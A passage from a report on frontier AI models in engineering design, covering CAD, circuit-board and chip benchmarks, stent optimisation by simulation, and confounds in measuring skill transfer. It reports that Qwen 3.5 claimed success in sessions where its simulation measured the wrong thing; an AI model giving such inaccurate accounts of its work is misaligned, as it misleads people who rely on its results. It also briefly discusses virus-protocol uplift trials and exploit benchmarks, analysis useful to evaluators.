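DeepSeek scores 30 points lower on the unpublished test, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar overall ability, scores 32 points lower. Memorisation could explain DeepSeek's drop, but PortBench may also be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. A drop from a public to an unpublished test is evidence of memorisation only when it is larger than the drop for comparable models, and even that comparison fails if those models memorised the public test too.

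New tasks rule out memorised answers but not practice on similar tasks. A bracket an engineer drew yesterday is new to every model, but a developer may have trained its model on 10,000 other brackets. To get round this, Epoch suggested testing models on something unusual and checking whether their scores still follow general ability. But outsiders who haven't seen a model's training data don't know what is unusual for it.

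Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a test of this sort, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to see whether models learn from experience, and models did poorly on it. One such result can't settle that question, partly because tests attract more attention when the best models do poorly than when they do as well as expected.

### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people either to a group that can use a model or to a control group, which usually has only the internet. Without random assignment, the people using the model might already be more skilled or motivated. The result is the difference in success, speed or quality between the groups.

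In one study described by CSIS, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 4.7 times the odds means less than 4.7 times the success rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the success rate with the model would be about 54%. If only 2% had succeeded, it would be less than 9%.

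The task may also be a poor substitute for the harm that worries people. Writing a protocol, for example, takes no laboratory skill. In a trial where 153 people did laboratory work, access to a model had no significant effect on whether they finished a multi-stage task. Access could still have an effect, because differences in rare successes are hard to detect. Suppose 5% of people finish with the internet alone and 10% finish when they also have a model. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

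In engineering, the comparison group should also have the CAD and simulation programs that engineers already use. A result from beginners may not hold for experienced engineers.

Uplift trials come closest to measuring practical danger, but like test scores, they don't show where an ability came from. To study transfer, researchers would have to repeat a trial with versions of a model that differ only in their training in another field. Trials also take time, so users might already have replaced the models being tested.

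### What can distort the results

Targeted training is the hardest confound to detect because developers seldom publish what they trained on. Epoch notes that developers invest heavily in specialised training tasks for particular industries, which suggests that skills don't transfer freely. Benchmarks make the problem worse because the fields that are easiest to test are often the ones in which models have been trained most. Private tasks protect against contamination, where the test's own questions or answers end up in the training data, but not against targeted training.

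Changing the harness can affect results as much as changing the model. Astra's successful mechanism designs fell from 22 to none when the harness stopped reporting which function had failed. CAISI keeps the harness and computing budget the same across models, which makes comparisons fair but may handicap a model that works better with other tools. METR chooses a harness for each model using a small set of practice tasks, which comes closer to the model's best performance but means that both the model and the harness can differ between results. A study of transfer needs the same harness before and after training, and preferably a second harness to check that the gain isn't specific to the first.

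Differences in budget can also make results misleading outside the laboratory. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations published 262% more severe software flaws than the 2025 average, after Anthropic had given some of them access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the increase may reflect more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found a single low-severity flaw.

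A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer separate them. Benchmarks usually reach this point within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Saturation helped to hide Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in exploit writing, which became clear only on newer tests. (Some early comparisons had also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.)

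The highest achievable score on a test may be well below 100%. ExploitGym is the test built on known flaws in real software, and its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of those flaws allow the attack the test requires. Epoch therefore treated 65% as full marks, so a raw score of 52% would count as 80%. If a model is near the maximum score in hacking but not in CAD, further progress will show up only in CAD, and skill in the two fields will seem to have stopped rising together.

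Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses a quarter of the set. If it would have solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the rest, it scores 45%, below an older model that solves 50% and refuses nothing. Excluding the refused tasks from the calculation only partly corrects this, because a model is more likely to refuse the most dangerous tasks, which may also be the hardest. In a safety test, failing to respond can instead improve a model's score. *FUSE*, for example, counts an empty answer as safe.

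Developers can avoid most refusals by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. Its score is a better estimate of the underlying ability and of what an attacker who got past the safeguards might be able to do, but a poor estimate of what an ordinary user of the public model can do. The two versions are also trained slightly differently, so they may differ in more than their willingness to answer. Outsiders rarely get access to the helpful-only version, so they have to rely on the developer's account. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that companies fail to draw out their models' full abilities and publish too little for others to judge the size of the shortfall.

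### What a convincing demonstration would need

To get the best evidence of transfer, a developer would train one copy of a frontier model on hacking and give a second copy the same amount of training on something unrelated, such as translation. It would then test both on machine design. The second copy is necessary because extra training of any kind might improve how a model handles long tasks.

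Before the test, the developer would search the training data for CAD scripts, simulation files and similar material, and let an outside group check the search. Both copies would be helpful-only and would use the same harness and budget. Practising engineers would write the tasks and keep them private. Some tasks would be easy enough for both copies to solve, and some would be too hard for either.

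With 100 tasks and scores around 50%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 14 points between two equally good models. With 400 tasks, this falls to 7 points. Giving both models the same tasks reduces it further, because the comparison can then be limited to tasks that only one model solved.

The developer should also state in advance which fields it expects to improve and which it doesn't. If hacking practice raised scores in firmware and simulation set-up but not in reading technical drawings, that would be evidence of a shared skill in writing and debugging code. An equal rise in every field would suggest general ability or a fault in the test. Engineers would then have to build some of the designs, without knowing which copy had produced them, to find out whether the gain matters outside the computer.

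Outsiders can do only a weaker version of this. They can estimate a new model's general ability from other fields, publish a prediction of how well it will do at machine design before anyone has tested it there, and compare the prediction with the result. The estimate must exclude machine-design benchmarks, because a good CAD score would raise the prediction it is meant to test. If the prediction turns out right for several developers with different priorities, transfer becomes more plausible, though they may all have bought the same CAD exercises for training.

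## Mechanical and electronic design

A new product usually begins as a drawing or a written specification. Engineers turn it into parts, fit them together, design a circuit board to go inside, and send the files to a manufacturer. Frontier models can now attempt all these jobs. They do best at rebuilding single parts from a drawing, and many of their mistakes show up only when somebody tries to make or assemble the parts.

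### How overlap scoring works

Many CAD tests compare the shape a model has drawn with a correct reference. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). A program lays one shape over the other and divides the volume they share by the volume they take up together:

IoU = shared volume / combined volume

Identical shapes score 1, and shapes that don't overlap at all score 0.

A useless part can still get a high score. Suppose the camera bracket, whose arm measures 100 × 30 × 3 millimetres, has a foot 40 millimetres long with two bolt holes 6.5 millimetres wide. The correct bracket contains about 12,400 cubic millimetres of steel. If a model omits the holes but draws everything else correctly, its bracket contains 12,600, and the IoU is 12,400 / 12,600, or 0.98, although nobody could bolt that bracket to a car. If another model draws the holes but makes the steel 3.3 millimetres thick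 instead of 3, the IoU falls to 0.91, even though that bracket would fit and be slightly stronger.

Comparing surfaces instead of volumes doesn't solve the problem. *CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026), a test from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also measured how much of each surface lies close to the other. "Close" means within 1% of the diagonal of the box enclosing the part, which is about 1.1 millimetres for the bracket. A bolt hole 4.5 millimetres wide instead of 6.5 would therefore get full marks, even though a 6-millimetre bolt would not fit through it.

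### Drawing a single part

The first version of *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 17,900 parts from 106 families, such as gears, springs and twist drills. About half of the families follow published industrial standards. In the main task, a model sees four views of a part and writes a CadQuery program to reproduce it. The result is scored by intersection over union (IoU), which measures how closely the two shapes overlap and has a maximum of 1. Among the general-purpose models whose programs usually ran, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average IoU, at only 0.28. The project's results page lists an average of 0.50 for OpenAI's older o3 model, but only 5.6% of its programs ran. If failures counted as zero, its average could not exceed 0.056, so the listed figure evidently leaves them out.

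The models tended to get the outline roughly right but the details wrong. They left out threads and rounded edges, according to Haozhe Zhang's post on *BenchCAD* (2026). They also set draft angles, the slight slopes that let a moulded part slide out of its mould, to zero. Overlap scoring is bad at catching such faults. BenchCAD measures overlap on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cubes. If the grid spans the length of the camera bracket, each cube is about 1.6 millimetres wide, while the thread on a 6-millimetre bolt is about 0.6 millimetres deep.

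One difficulty for the models is interpreting pictures of a part. The team asked them the same 2,400 numerical questions twice, once with pictures of the part and once with its CAD program. The best score was 84% with the program and 59% with the pictures. The score with blank pictures was still 38%, so the real pictures added only about 21 percentage points.

More recent agents do better with drawings, even under stricter marking. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), written by three employees of the company gNucleus AI, tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 100 tasks. The agents used FreeCAD, a free CAD program, and had to save each part with its modelling steps so that an engineer could change a dimension later. In 30 tasks they created a part from a written description, in 30 they created a part and then an edited version of it, and in 40 they rebuilt a part from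 an engineering drawing.

Each part gets two scores between 0 and 1. The geometry score, g, compares properties such as volume and surface area with those of a reference. A volume error of 1% or more earns nothing for volume, so the bracket without holes, which has 1.6% too much steel, would get no credit there. The specification score, s, covers named dimensions such as the diameter of a hole. In a task with ten or more of these, every wrong or missing dimension costs a tenth of the score. The two combine as follows:

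score = 2gs / (g + s)

A zero for either geometry or specification makes the whole score zero. One task was a trussed plate with 86 named dimensions. Astra earned 0.50 for geometry and 0.30 for specification, with seven dimensions wrong or missing, for an overall score of 0.375. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew a shape of similar quality but had 12 dimensions wrong or missing and scored zero. Nine of the 13 combinations scored zero on the plate, while Claude Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, scored 0.999.

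Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, had the highest average over all 100 tasks, at 61%. Astra averaged 57% in Codex and was cheaper and faster, at about $3.20 and 14 minutes per task. Comparing Opus 5.5 with its predecessor in the same harness is more relevant to the question of transfer.

| Task | Claude Opus 5 (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Create a part from text | 49.5 | 50.9 |
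| Create a part from text, then edit it | 36.5 | 39.7 |
| Rebuild a part from a drawing | 62.6 | 84.7 |
| All tasks | 50.9 | 61.0 |

Almost all of the gain came from drawings. A general improvement in engineering ability should also have raised text scores, unless drawing scores rise faster with general ability. Anthropic may have improved the model's vision or trained it on engineering drawings, and the scores fit either explanation.

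Editing produced the lowest scores. The best combination averaged 44%, and all 13 scored zero on the same five tasks. Zhang also calls editing the models' weakest point and says it makes up most CAD work. But the evidence is less clear because Chen and colleagues' test doesn't measure editing alone. The agent has to draw the original part before changing it, and mistakes in the original lower the final score. An agent that earns 0.5 for the original and 1.0 for the edited part gets 0.67 for the task. When BenchCAD supplied a correct program and asked for a change, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 closed 86.5% of the gap in overlap between the old part and the target. Changing a number was nearly solved, while rebuilding several features at once remained difficult.

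Engineers sometimes have a part but no drawing of it. Chip Ganassi Racing, an American motor-racing team, is testing OpenAI's agents on such parts. A 3D scanner records a part as points and surfaces, which a workshop can't easily edit. The agent turns the scan into a solid CAD model and prepares two-dimensional drawings for manufacture. Matthew Ortman, an engineer at the team, told OpenAI that the agent makes the corrections he points out, according to Innovation Post, an Italian industry news site. Engineers still check the dimensions and whether the part can be made.

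This is harder than tracing a surface. A scanner may record a hole as 7.96 millimetres wide, and somebody has to decide whether the designer meant 8. A scan also can't show how the maker hardened the metal or how much variation the part can tolerate. Sports Illustrated's *Alex Palou and Chip Ganassi Racing Are Only Getting Started With OpenAI* reported that OpenAI sponsors all three of the team's cars, so the team's praise is weak evidence that the agent handles such decisions well.

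### Putting the parts together

BenchCAD 2.0, released on 12 October 2026, covers more of the design process than the first version. Its 100 private cases span six tasks, including making parts from dimensioned drawings, assembling parts that are supplied or must first be drawn, reconstructing objects from 3D views, and working out the connections on a circuit board. A program scores shape, position and electrical connections against reference files, without using a language model as judge.

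At their highest reasoning settings, Astra scored 0.59 out of 1, Opus 5.5 scored 0.57 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, scored 0.41. The gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 is too small to rank them. In Chen and colleagues' test, which also had 100 tasks, a 3-point gap between two harnesses had a 95% interval from about −1 to 7 points. Astra was clearly cheaper and faster than Opus 5.5. It averaged $11 in model fees per case and took a median of 62 minutes, compared with $28 and 224 minutes for Opus 5.5.

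The most common failure was a correct part in the wrong place. Among the types of part that scored zero in assemblies, between 83% and 96% had the right shape, depending on the model. In a rotary clamping mechanism, Astra worked out two possible positions for a set of 36 jaws and used the wrong one, which put every jaw 22 millimetres out of place. If each jaw is less than 22 millimetres wide in the direction of the shift, it doesn't overlap its reference at all, and a score based only on overlap would be the same as if the jaws were missing.

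Innovation Post points out that a rendered image of such an assembly can still look convincing. An engineer who approves the design from the picture may not discover the fault until the parts arrive. A collision test might also miss it if the jaws fit in both positions. The agent has to go back to the drawing and measure the distance from a fixed feature to the jaw.

Models have improved quickly at a related task, spotting other people's assembly mistakes. Epoch AI gave them photos of half-built IKEA furniture, the instruction manual and a zoom tool, and asked which steps had gone wrong. Astra scored 80%, while the best model in November 2025 had scored 28%, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini : lequel repère le mieux les erreurs de montage IKEA ?*. Epoch sees this as a sign of the spatial reasoning that mechanical repair requires, but warns that results from 60 photos of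 three pieces of furniture may be weak evidence about other physical tasks. The manual also shows what each step should look like, whereas an agent designing a new clamp has no such picture to compare with its work.

An assembly that has to move needs more than correctly placed parts. Axios reported that, at the launch of Astra, OpenAI presented an animated car transmission that the model had made in FreeCAD and Blender, a 3D animation program. Animation software can turn two gears at whatever speeds the animator chooses, even if their teeth pass through each other, so the animation alone doesn't show that the transmission would work.

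Newer tests therefore check function as well as shape. *CAD-bench* has 17 tasks, ranging from basic solids to screw threads that must fit together and gear trains that must turn. *CADEngBench* (2026) checks whether a part still meets its requirements after someone changes its dimensions, and whether it joins correctly to other parts. On this test, current models struggled with precise assembly and with edits that affect how a part works. These results agree with the earlier simulator tests of clamps and alarm clocks.

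### Circuit boards

An electronic design starts with a schematic, a diagram of which component pins connect to which. The designer then arranges the components on the board and routes copper tracks between them. OpenAI says Astra can take a finished schematic and produce a complete board layout in KiCad, a free program for designing circuit boards. The claim covers the layout step but not choosing the components or designing the circuit, which someone has to do before the schematic is finished.

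EEBench, a test of AI agents on electrical engineering, covers more of those steps. Astra scored 69.3% (±10 points), according to Hackaday's *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (2026). Claude Opus 5 did about as well but was slower and cost more. The people who run EEBench also develop atopile, a system for designing KiCad boards in code, and promote it for use by AI agents. This gives them an interest in agents doing well, though they also concluded that hardware engineers are not in danger of losing their jobs soon.

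In 2024, Hackaday looked at using language models to design circuit boards and concluded that people might as well do the work by hand. It now considers a model a reasonable shortcut for a quick prototype. A board for mass production must also work in unusual conditions, and several engineers check and test it before production starts.

In one BenchCAD 2.0 case, Astra had to reconstruct the connections of a board with 101 components. It put ground and three supply lines (3.3 volts, 5 volts and VDD) in a single net, which is a set of points joined by copper. The supplies on a board built from these connections would short-circuit as soon as the power came on.

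Position errors in an assembly may require careful measurement to find, but a program can find this error with a simple rule: no supply may share a net with ground. BenchCAD reports that the models had not run specific checks for short circuits or missing connections in their answers. Adding such a check to the harness, or training a model to run one, might therefore prevent the mistake without improving the model's understanding of circuits. The rule would not catch every fault. A sensor wired to the wrong pin breaks no general law of electronics, so detecting it requires information about what the circuit is for.

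### From files to a working device

On 3 November, OpenAI presented a voice-controlled device that sits on a desk and lets its user talk to Codex. Two employees developed it with Astra as a side project in less than a week. Astra drew up the requirements, designed the casing and its internal supports, chose the electronic components, laid out the circuit board, and wrote the firmware and the software that connects the device to Codex. A contract manufacturer then made a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

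The employees did not edit Astra's files directly, but they decided what to build, guided each round of changes and checked the results. "Designed without human edits" describes the files fairly but leaves out this help. An employee who notices that a button is out of reach and tells the model has done part of the design work. Neither Innovation Post nor Diario TI reports how many such corrections there were, or how long a similar device would have taken without the model. The experiment shows that two people working with Astra can finish a device, but it doesn't measure uplift.

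The design needed several rounds of revision before it was ready for manufacture. Some dimensions did not meet the required tolerances (the amounts by which a finished part may differ from its drawing). Other features could not be made with the available manufacturing processes. The files also lacked some details needed to assemble the components correctly.

Tolerances are easy to miss on a screen because a CAD model shows parts with exact dimensions, which real parts don't have. Suppose the drawings give a circuit board and the slot that holds it the same width, 60 millimetres, and that either can come out up to 0.2 millimetres too wide or too narrow. The board fits perfectly in the model, but about half of the manufactured boards would be too wide for their slots. For every board to go in, the designer has to specify a slot width of at least 60.4 millimetres, and then find another way to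 stop the narrow boards from rattling.

The drawing with the 60-millimetre slot and the corrected drawing would both score close to 1 for overlap. A benchmark could check tolerances only if its designers knew which machine would make the part, because a milling machine can match a specified dimension far more closely than a cheap 3D printer can.

Desk gadgets also tolerate design errors, because they carry hardly any load. OpenAI chose the example itself, and Diario TI notes that all the figures in the announcement come from the company. By one of those figures, OpenAI's hardware and infrastructure teams used 23 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) in October as in February. This shows that engineers are using the models much more, but it doesn't show that they are designing better hardware. OpenAI's work with Mazda on airflow around cars is still at the research stage.

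### Designing a chip

OpenAI gives AI a large part in the design of Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running trained models. Engineers describe a chip's circuits in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which design software converts into a layout. Jalapeño took nine months to go from its first RTL to tapeout, when the finished design goes to the chip factory. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, said this usually takes 18 months to two years.

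The models worked on small pieces of the design. In one case, a model rewrote a multiplier so that it took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI's engineers estimate that such changes reduced the area of logic cells by about 13% in the unit that handles parallel calculations and 10% in the unit that multiplies matrices. The changes worked in the finished chips. OpenAI also reports gains of up to 14% on a graphics processor from the chipmaker AMD, which has included some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacture.

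Chip design suits a language model much better than clamp design does, partly because circuits can be described in text, as register-transfer level (RTL) code. After each rewrite of the code, Synopsys design tools can check that the new circuit behaves the same as the old one, then estimate its area, speed and power use. A model can try many versions and discard the ones that fail before anyone pays to make the chip.

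OpenAI now uses the same kind of problem to compare successive models. It gives each model two open-source processor cores and asks it to increase the number of instructions they complete per second. A change that cuts the time for an instruction from four clock cycles to three helps only if the clock keeps more than three-quarters of its old speed. The model has to balance cycle count against clock speed, but the result is a single number that a computer can calculate.

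How much time the models saved is harder to estimate. Ho compares the project with those of other companies, which had different teams and chips. He stresses that OpenAI's engineers were very good and that the models made them more productive without replacing them. A talented team starting from scratch might have been faster than average even without the models. The first version of the chip also left room for improvement, since a later revision reportedly delivers up to 25% more performance for the same power.

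Jalapeño is still the best evidence in this field that a model's technical work can hold up in manufacturing. But the work is close to programming, the skill developers train their models in most, and the models were internal to OpenAI. The result may be due more to coding skill, or to training on chip designs, than to a general talent for engineering.

### What a score of 0.875 might mean

When it announced the device, OpenAI also said that a newer, unnamed internal model had scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, compared with 0.594 for Astra. Reports on the announcement contain no independent check of the newer model's score. If the score is right, the model fell short of a perfect score by about a third as much as Astra did.

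Targeted training probably explains much of this. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has invited engineering and software companies to help define how its models are trained for this work. AI developers also have a reason to care about this test, since BenchCAD says that some of them cite the test's first version in their safety documents. Developers could still train models on similar drawings even though the 100 cases are private.

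The first BenchCAD study shows how much such practice can raise scores. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, with about 2 billion parameters, on BenchCAD parts. On the results page, its average IoU rises from 0.003 to 0.752, compared with 0.28 for the best general-purpose model whose programs usually ran. This higher score does not mean that the small model had become the better engineer.

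The skill also carried over only partly to unfamiliar parts. When the team left ten of the 106 families out of the training, the overall average IoU fell from 0.752 to 0.714. If the test samples all families equally and the other scores stayed the same, the average for the ten missing families fell by about 0.4. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the improvement on unseen families as limited.

A narrower change could also have produced much of the rise. Most of the part types that scored zero in assemblies already had the right shape. A model that learned to measure positions before submitting an answer would gain many marks without drawing any better, and it would gain more by checking for short circuits. OpenAI could have added both checks through training or by changing the harness, and it had three weeks to do so between the publication of the BenchCAD results and its announcement.

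General progress may have contributed too. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model gained about 5 points over its predecessor on a test of professional work, 6 on an internal test of longer projects and 9 on a test of scientific computing. If this is the model that scored 0.875 on BenchCAD, its 28-point gain there is three to five times as large as the others. The comparison is rough because the same improvement in ability may raise scores by different amounts on different benchmarks, but it suggests training or tools aimed at design.

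OpenAI could make the figure more informative by publishing the scores for each of the six tasks. If only the scores for assemblies and circuit boards rose, that would suggest the model had learned to check its work for known faults. Outsiders could then test the released model on types of parts that appear in neither version of BenchCAD, and have a workshop make some of the parts it designs.

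## Simulation and design optimisation

Building a part is the surest way to test its design, but it is slow and expensive, so engineers simulate most designs first. A simulation predicts how the part will perform, and an engineer or an AI agent can compare that prediction with a requirement.

### From a drawing to a stress figure

For the camera bracket, finite-element analysis starts with the CAD solid. A meshing program splits it into elements, which meet at points called nodes. The engineer enters the stiffness of the steel and sets the boundary conditions, which define where the part can't move and where forces act on it. Here the bolts hold the foot still, and the camera pulls on the end of the arm with a force of 50 newtons.

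The solver then looks for the shape in which the bracket's resistance balances the load. If the part bends only slightly and springs back, this comes down to one matrix equation:

Ku = f

The list f contains the forces on the nodes, u contains the nodes' unknown movements, and the matrix K describes how strongly the elements resist deformation. The stresses follow from u. For the plain flat arm, the highest stress should be close to the 111 megapascals from the textbook formula, and the tip should sink by about 1.2 millimetres. The stress is well below the steel's limit, so the arm passes.

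Simulations take much longer when metal bends permanently or parts press against each other, because K changes as the part moves and the solver has to apply the load in many small steps. Suppose each simulation takes two hours and the part has 1,650 adjustable values. Changing each value once to see which changes help would take 1,651 simulations, including one of the original design, or about 138 days if they ran one after another.

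### Redesigning a stent

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a part with about that many values and a budget of 15 simulations. The part was a stent, a small scaffold of zigzag metal struts that a doctor expands with a balloon to hold a narrowed blood vessel open. It was made of magnesium, which dissolves in the body over time but tolerates less deformation than the alloys in permanent stents. Expansion strains the metal most at the 60 bends between the struts, and damage begins there.

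The goal was to lower the 90th percentile of the strains in those bends, a value that only six bends could exceed. Within small tolerances, the new stent also had to be as wide inside as the original, shorten no more as it expanded and use no more metal.

Astra wrote short text files that set the stent's dimensions, from the width of all the struts down to small bumps on the edge of one bend. Other software built each design in CAD, meshed it and simulated it. Astra then received the strain in every bend and could analyse the full results with its own Python programs. It could submit up to three designs at once, with a prediction for each.

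It tried three ideas in the first round. Longer straight sections lowered the score by 15% but left the expanded stent too narrow. Wider tips on the bends, with shorter straight sections, increased the strain. Reshaping the edges of every bend lowered the score by 24% but made the stent shorten slightly too much. Later rounds combined the reshaped edges with longer straight sections, and the thirteenth design met every limit and scored 32% below the original. The model calls cost $19.44 and the run took 35 hours. Rebuilding and remeshing the same design changes the score by at most about 2.5% of the original value, so the gain is real within the simulation.

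The search was smaller than the figure of 1,650 values suggests, because most of Astra's designs used only two or three shapes of bend, each repeated around the stent. Such a design can be described with 27 to 40 numbers. But Astra chose this simplification itself, whereas an engineer normally has to make it before a conventional optimiser can start.

Astra relied on both general knowledge and the simulation results. In an earlier trial, one call to the model produced a design that lowered the score by 7.5%. When the researchers removed every reference to physics but kept the same numbers, the model's proposal brought no gain. It had responded to high strain near three points that hold the stent in place in the simulation but don't exist in a real stent. In another control, the researchers shuffled the strain figures between bends. Astra then predicted the highest strains at the bends with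 the highest shuffled figures, and stopped aiming its corrections at the bends that were actually under the most strain. The control covered only a few continuations of one run, but it suggests that Astra used the results rather than relying only on general knowledge of stent design.

Knowledge of mechanics from pretraining and practice at analysing data with code could explain this behaviour, but so could targeted training on simulation work.

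The optimisation used a simplified simulation that left out crimping, the step in which a machine squeezes the stent onto the balloon. A colleague ran one of Astra's earlier designs, which had scored 25% below the original, through a detailed model of the whole process. The strain, measured in the same way, was 14% lower than in the original, and damage at the worst spot was 63% lower. However, two measures that the score didn't cover were worse than in the original. A larger share of the metal passed the threshold for serious damage (8.6%, compared with 7.0%), and crimping took about 16% more force. The best design hasn't been run through the detailed model, and all the evidence for both designs comes from simulation.

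### How conventional optimisers compare

Tosca, an industrial optimiser, moves the points on the surface of a mesh in small steps to even out the stress. With the same budget, it lowered the stent's score by 10% by its third simulation and then stopped improving. The stress it was minimising kept falling, but strain built up in small areas that it was not allowed to reshape. When Tosca started from Astra's one-call design instead, it lowered that design's score by another 14%, to 20% below the original. The agent was better at changing the stent's proportions, while Tosca was good at refining a design whose proportions were already sound.

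The comparison favoured Astra because it could read the score and all the limits, whereas the researchers set Tosca to optimise peak stress and gave it only the limit on metal. They also tried two Tosca set-ups that were closer to the real score. Both did worse, but the researchers accept that a Tosca expert might succeed. They therefore added two simpler problems, one of which was Tosca's own example of a plate with a hole.

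| Problem | Adjustable values | Reduction by AI agents | Reduction by conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stent | About 1,650 | 32% (Astra, main run) | 10% (Tosca) |
| Plate with a hole | Up to 26 | 27–47% (four models, 12 runs) | 36% (Tosca) |
| Single bend | 4 | 10–22% (nine full sessions) | 9–15% (Bayesian optimisation, five runs) |

Agents beat Tosca in nine of the 12 runs on the plate, which is stronger evidence than the stent result because the plate problem was chosen to suit Tosca. On the single bend, the agents' advantage was much smaller over Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to earlier results and uses it to choose the next design. Another ten agent sessions ended early, mostly because they ran out of money, and achieved at most 6%. Agents seem most useful when a part's adjustable values far outnumber the simulations the budget allows, although these three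 problems also differ in other ways.

### What people had to set up

Before Astra's first call, the researchers had written the simulation, the summary of its results, the score and its limits, and the code that defined what could change on the stent. That code took the most work, and each new part needs its own version. Astra helped extend it by requesting changes to the stent that the code didn't allow. One of these requests led to the bumps on the edges of the bends.

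Even wording the limit on how much the stent could shorten took expertise. The original stent is 38.7 millimetres long and shortens by 1.33 millimetres, or 3.4%. If a designer lengthens it to 41 millimetres and it still shortens by 1.33 millimetres, the percentage falls to 3.2%, although nothing has improved. Some of the model's early proposals did lengthen the stent, so the researchers set the limit in millimetres rather than as a percentage.

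In a separate test, Starostina and colleagues asked six models to write a whole study from a plain description. The task was to shape a metal bar so that it strained as little as possible when pulled, without using more metal or lowering the pulling force. The researchers already knew the answer, a bar of uniform width. Five of the models, including Astra, set up the right problem in 10 of 11 sessions. The sixth, Qwen 3.5, an older open-weight model, did so in one of nine.

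In five of Qwen's failures, the first simulation never ran, partly because of a fault in how the harness passed on error messages, so the failure was obvious. The other three were more dangerous because the simulation ran but measured the wrong thing: an elastic material instead of one that deforms permanently, a pulling force of zero, or no strain at all. Qwen reported success each time, so, counting its one correct study, three of its four apparent successes were false.

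### Testing whether a design works

Several benchmarks now use simulation to check designs. Son and colleagues used one of them, Hephaestus-CCX, to study solver feedback. For each of its 50 design briefs, an agent can choose any shape that meets the requirements. The off-road frame, for example, must keep its stress below 246.7 megapascals, move no more than 25 millimetres at the driver's helmet, and withstand 1.5 times the rollover load without buckling. The benchmark supplies the loads and solver settings, but the agent has to label the surfaces the loads apply to.

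After a single report from the solver, only one of 400 revised designs passed every check. Later repairs included substantive engineering changes, such as replacing a steel column that was too slender with a braced box that could carry its load. The agent also reduced a spacecraft panel from about 70 kilograms per square metre to 4.2 by modelling it as a lightweight sandwich structure with the same outline. A reviewer looking at pictures would probably have missed the panel's original fault.

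Repairing a design also seems to be a different skill from producing a good first draft. On single parts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had the best first result, meeting 32.7% of the requirements, but it met 31.4% after feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 improved from 23.3% to 42.1%.

*CADEngBench* more narrowly tests whether a generated part responds to a load in the same way as a reference part. It evaluated eight models older than Astra, with one attempt per task. Of 2,400 programs for new parts, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and only 432 of those also met the dimensional and manufacturing requirements.

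For 164 of the parts, the benchmark also simulated the generated version and the reference under identical loads, often at several sizes. Of 1,809 attempts, 573 failed before the solver started because of problems with the mesh or the boundary conditions, and only five failed in the solver itself. But in 554 of the roughly 1,150 comparisons that ran to the end (about 48%), the generated version broke an engineering limit or disagreed with the reference, so a completed simulation was weak evidence that the part was right.

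Checking a part only at its default size can miss this kind of fault. In one generated flange, changing the radius also moved the bolt holes and the base of the cone, which should have stayed in place. The simulation solved for every version, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference. Comparison with a reference can be too strict, though, because a part much stiffer than the reference fails even if it would work better.

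The third benchmark, FunCADBench, is the set of 46 mechanisms from Zhang and colleagues. It tests motion with a simulator that treats most parts as rigid, so it can show whether a clamp closes but not whether its handle would break. Even simulating motion requires some simplification. When the simulator calculated the contact between individual gear teeth, it took about 90 minutes to compute six seconds of a gearbox's motion, so agents could instead replace the teeth with a formula for the torque they transmit.

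| Model | All 46 mechanisms | 15 most complex |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 19 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 0 |

Grok solved 36 when it had up to eight attempts and could read its earlier records, so the ranking depends heavily on the budget. Astra also set up the final tests for all four models, so any weakness in that setup could have affected every score.

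Access to a simulator helped Astra much less than knowing what to test. Astra solved one mechanism when it had only the requirements, eight when it also had a simulator, and 22 when the harness turned each requirement into a physical test and reported what went wrong.

Fable's gripper passed a short trial in which it grasped a block, held it and let go. When the harness ran the cycle twice without resetting the block, the block tipped over after the first release and the gripper closed on nothing the second time. Fable then widened the pads and the support and lowered the maximum input force, and the gripper passed both cycles.

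### Airflow and crashes at Mazda

OpenAI's research with the Japanese carmaker Mazda covers simulations of crashes as well as airflow. There are no independent results yet.

Airflow around a car and crashes are both harder to simulate than the bracket. Air behind a car breaks into swirls of many sizes, and halving the width of the cells in every direction multiplies their number by eight, so engineers approximate the smaller swirls. If a new mirror appears to reduce drag by 2%, the difference may come from the approximation or from a different mesh. In a crash, metal folds, tears and strikes other parts within a fraction of a second, and a small change in where a panel first buckles can change the rest of the crash.

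To show that an agent had improved a car, Mazda would need to compare the agent's predictions with wind tunnel or crash test measurements. It would also need to compare the agent's results with those of its own engineers, since carmakers already optimise airflow and crash safety by computer.

### When a wrong simulation looks successful

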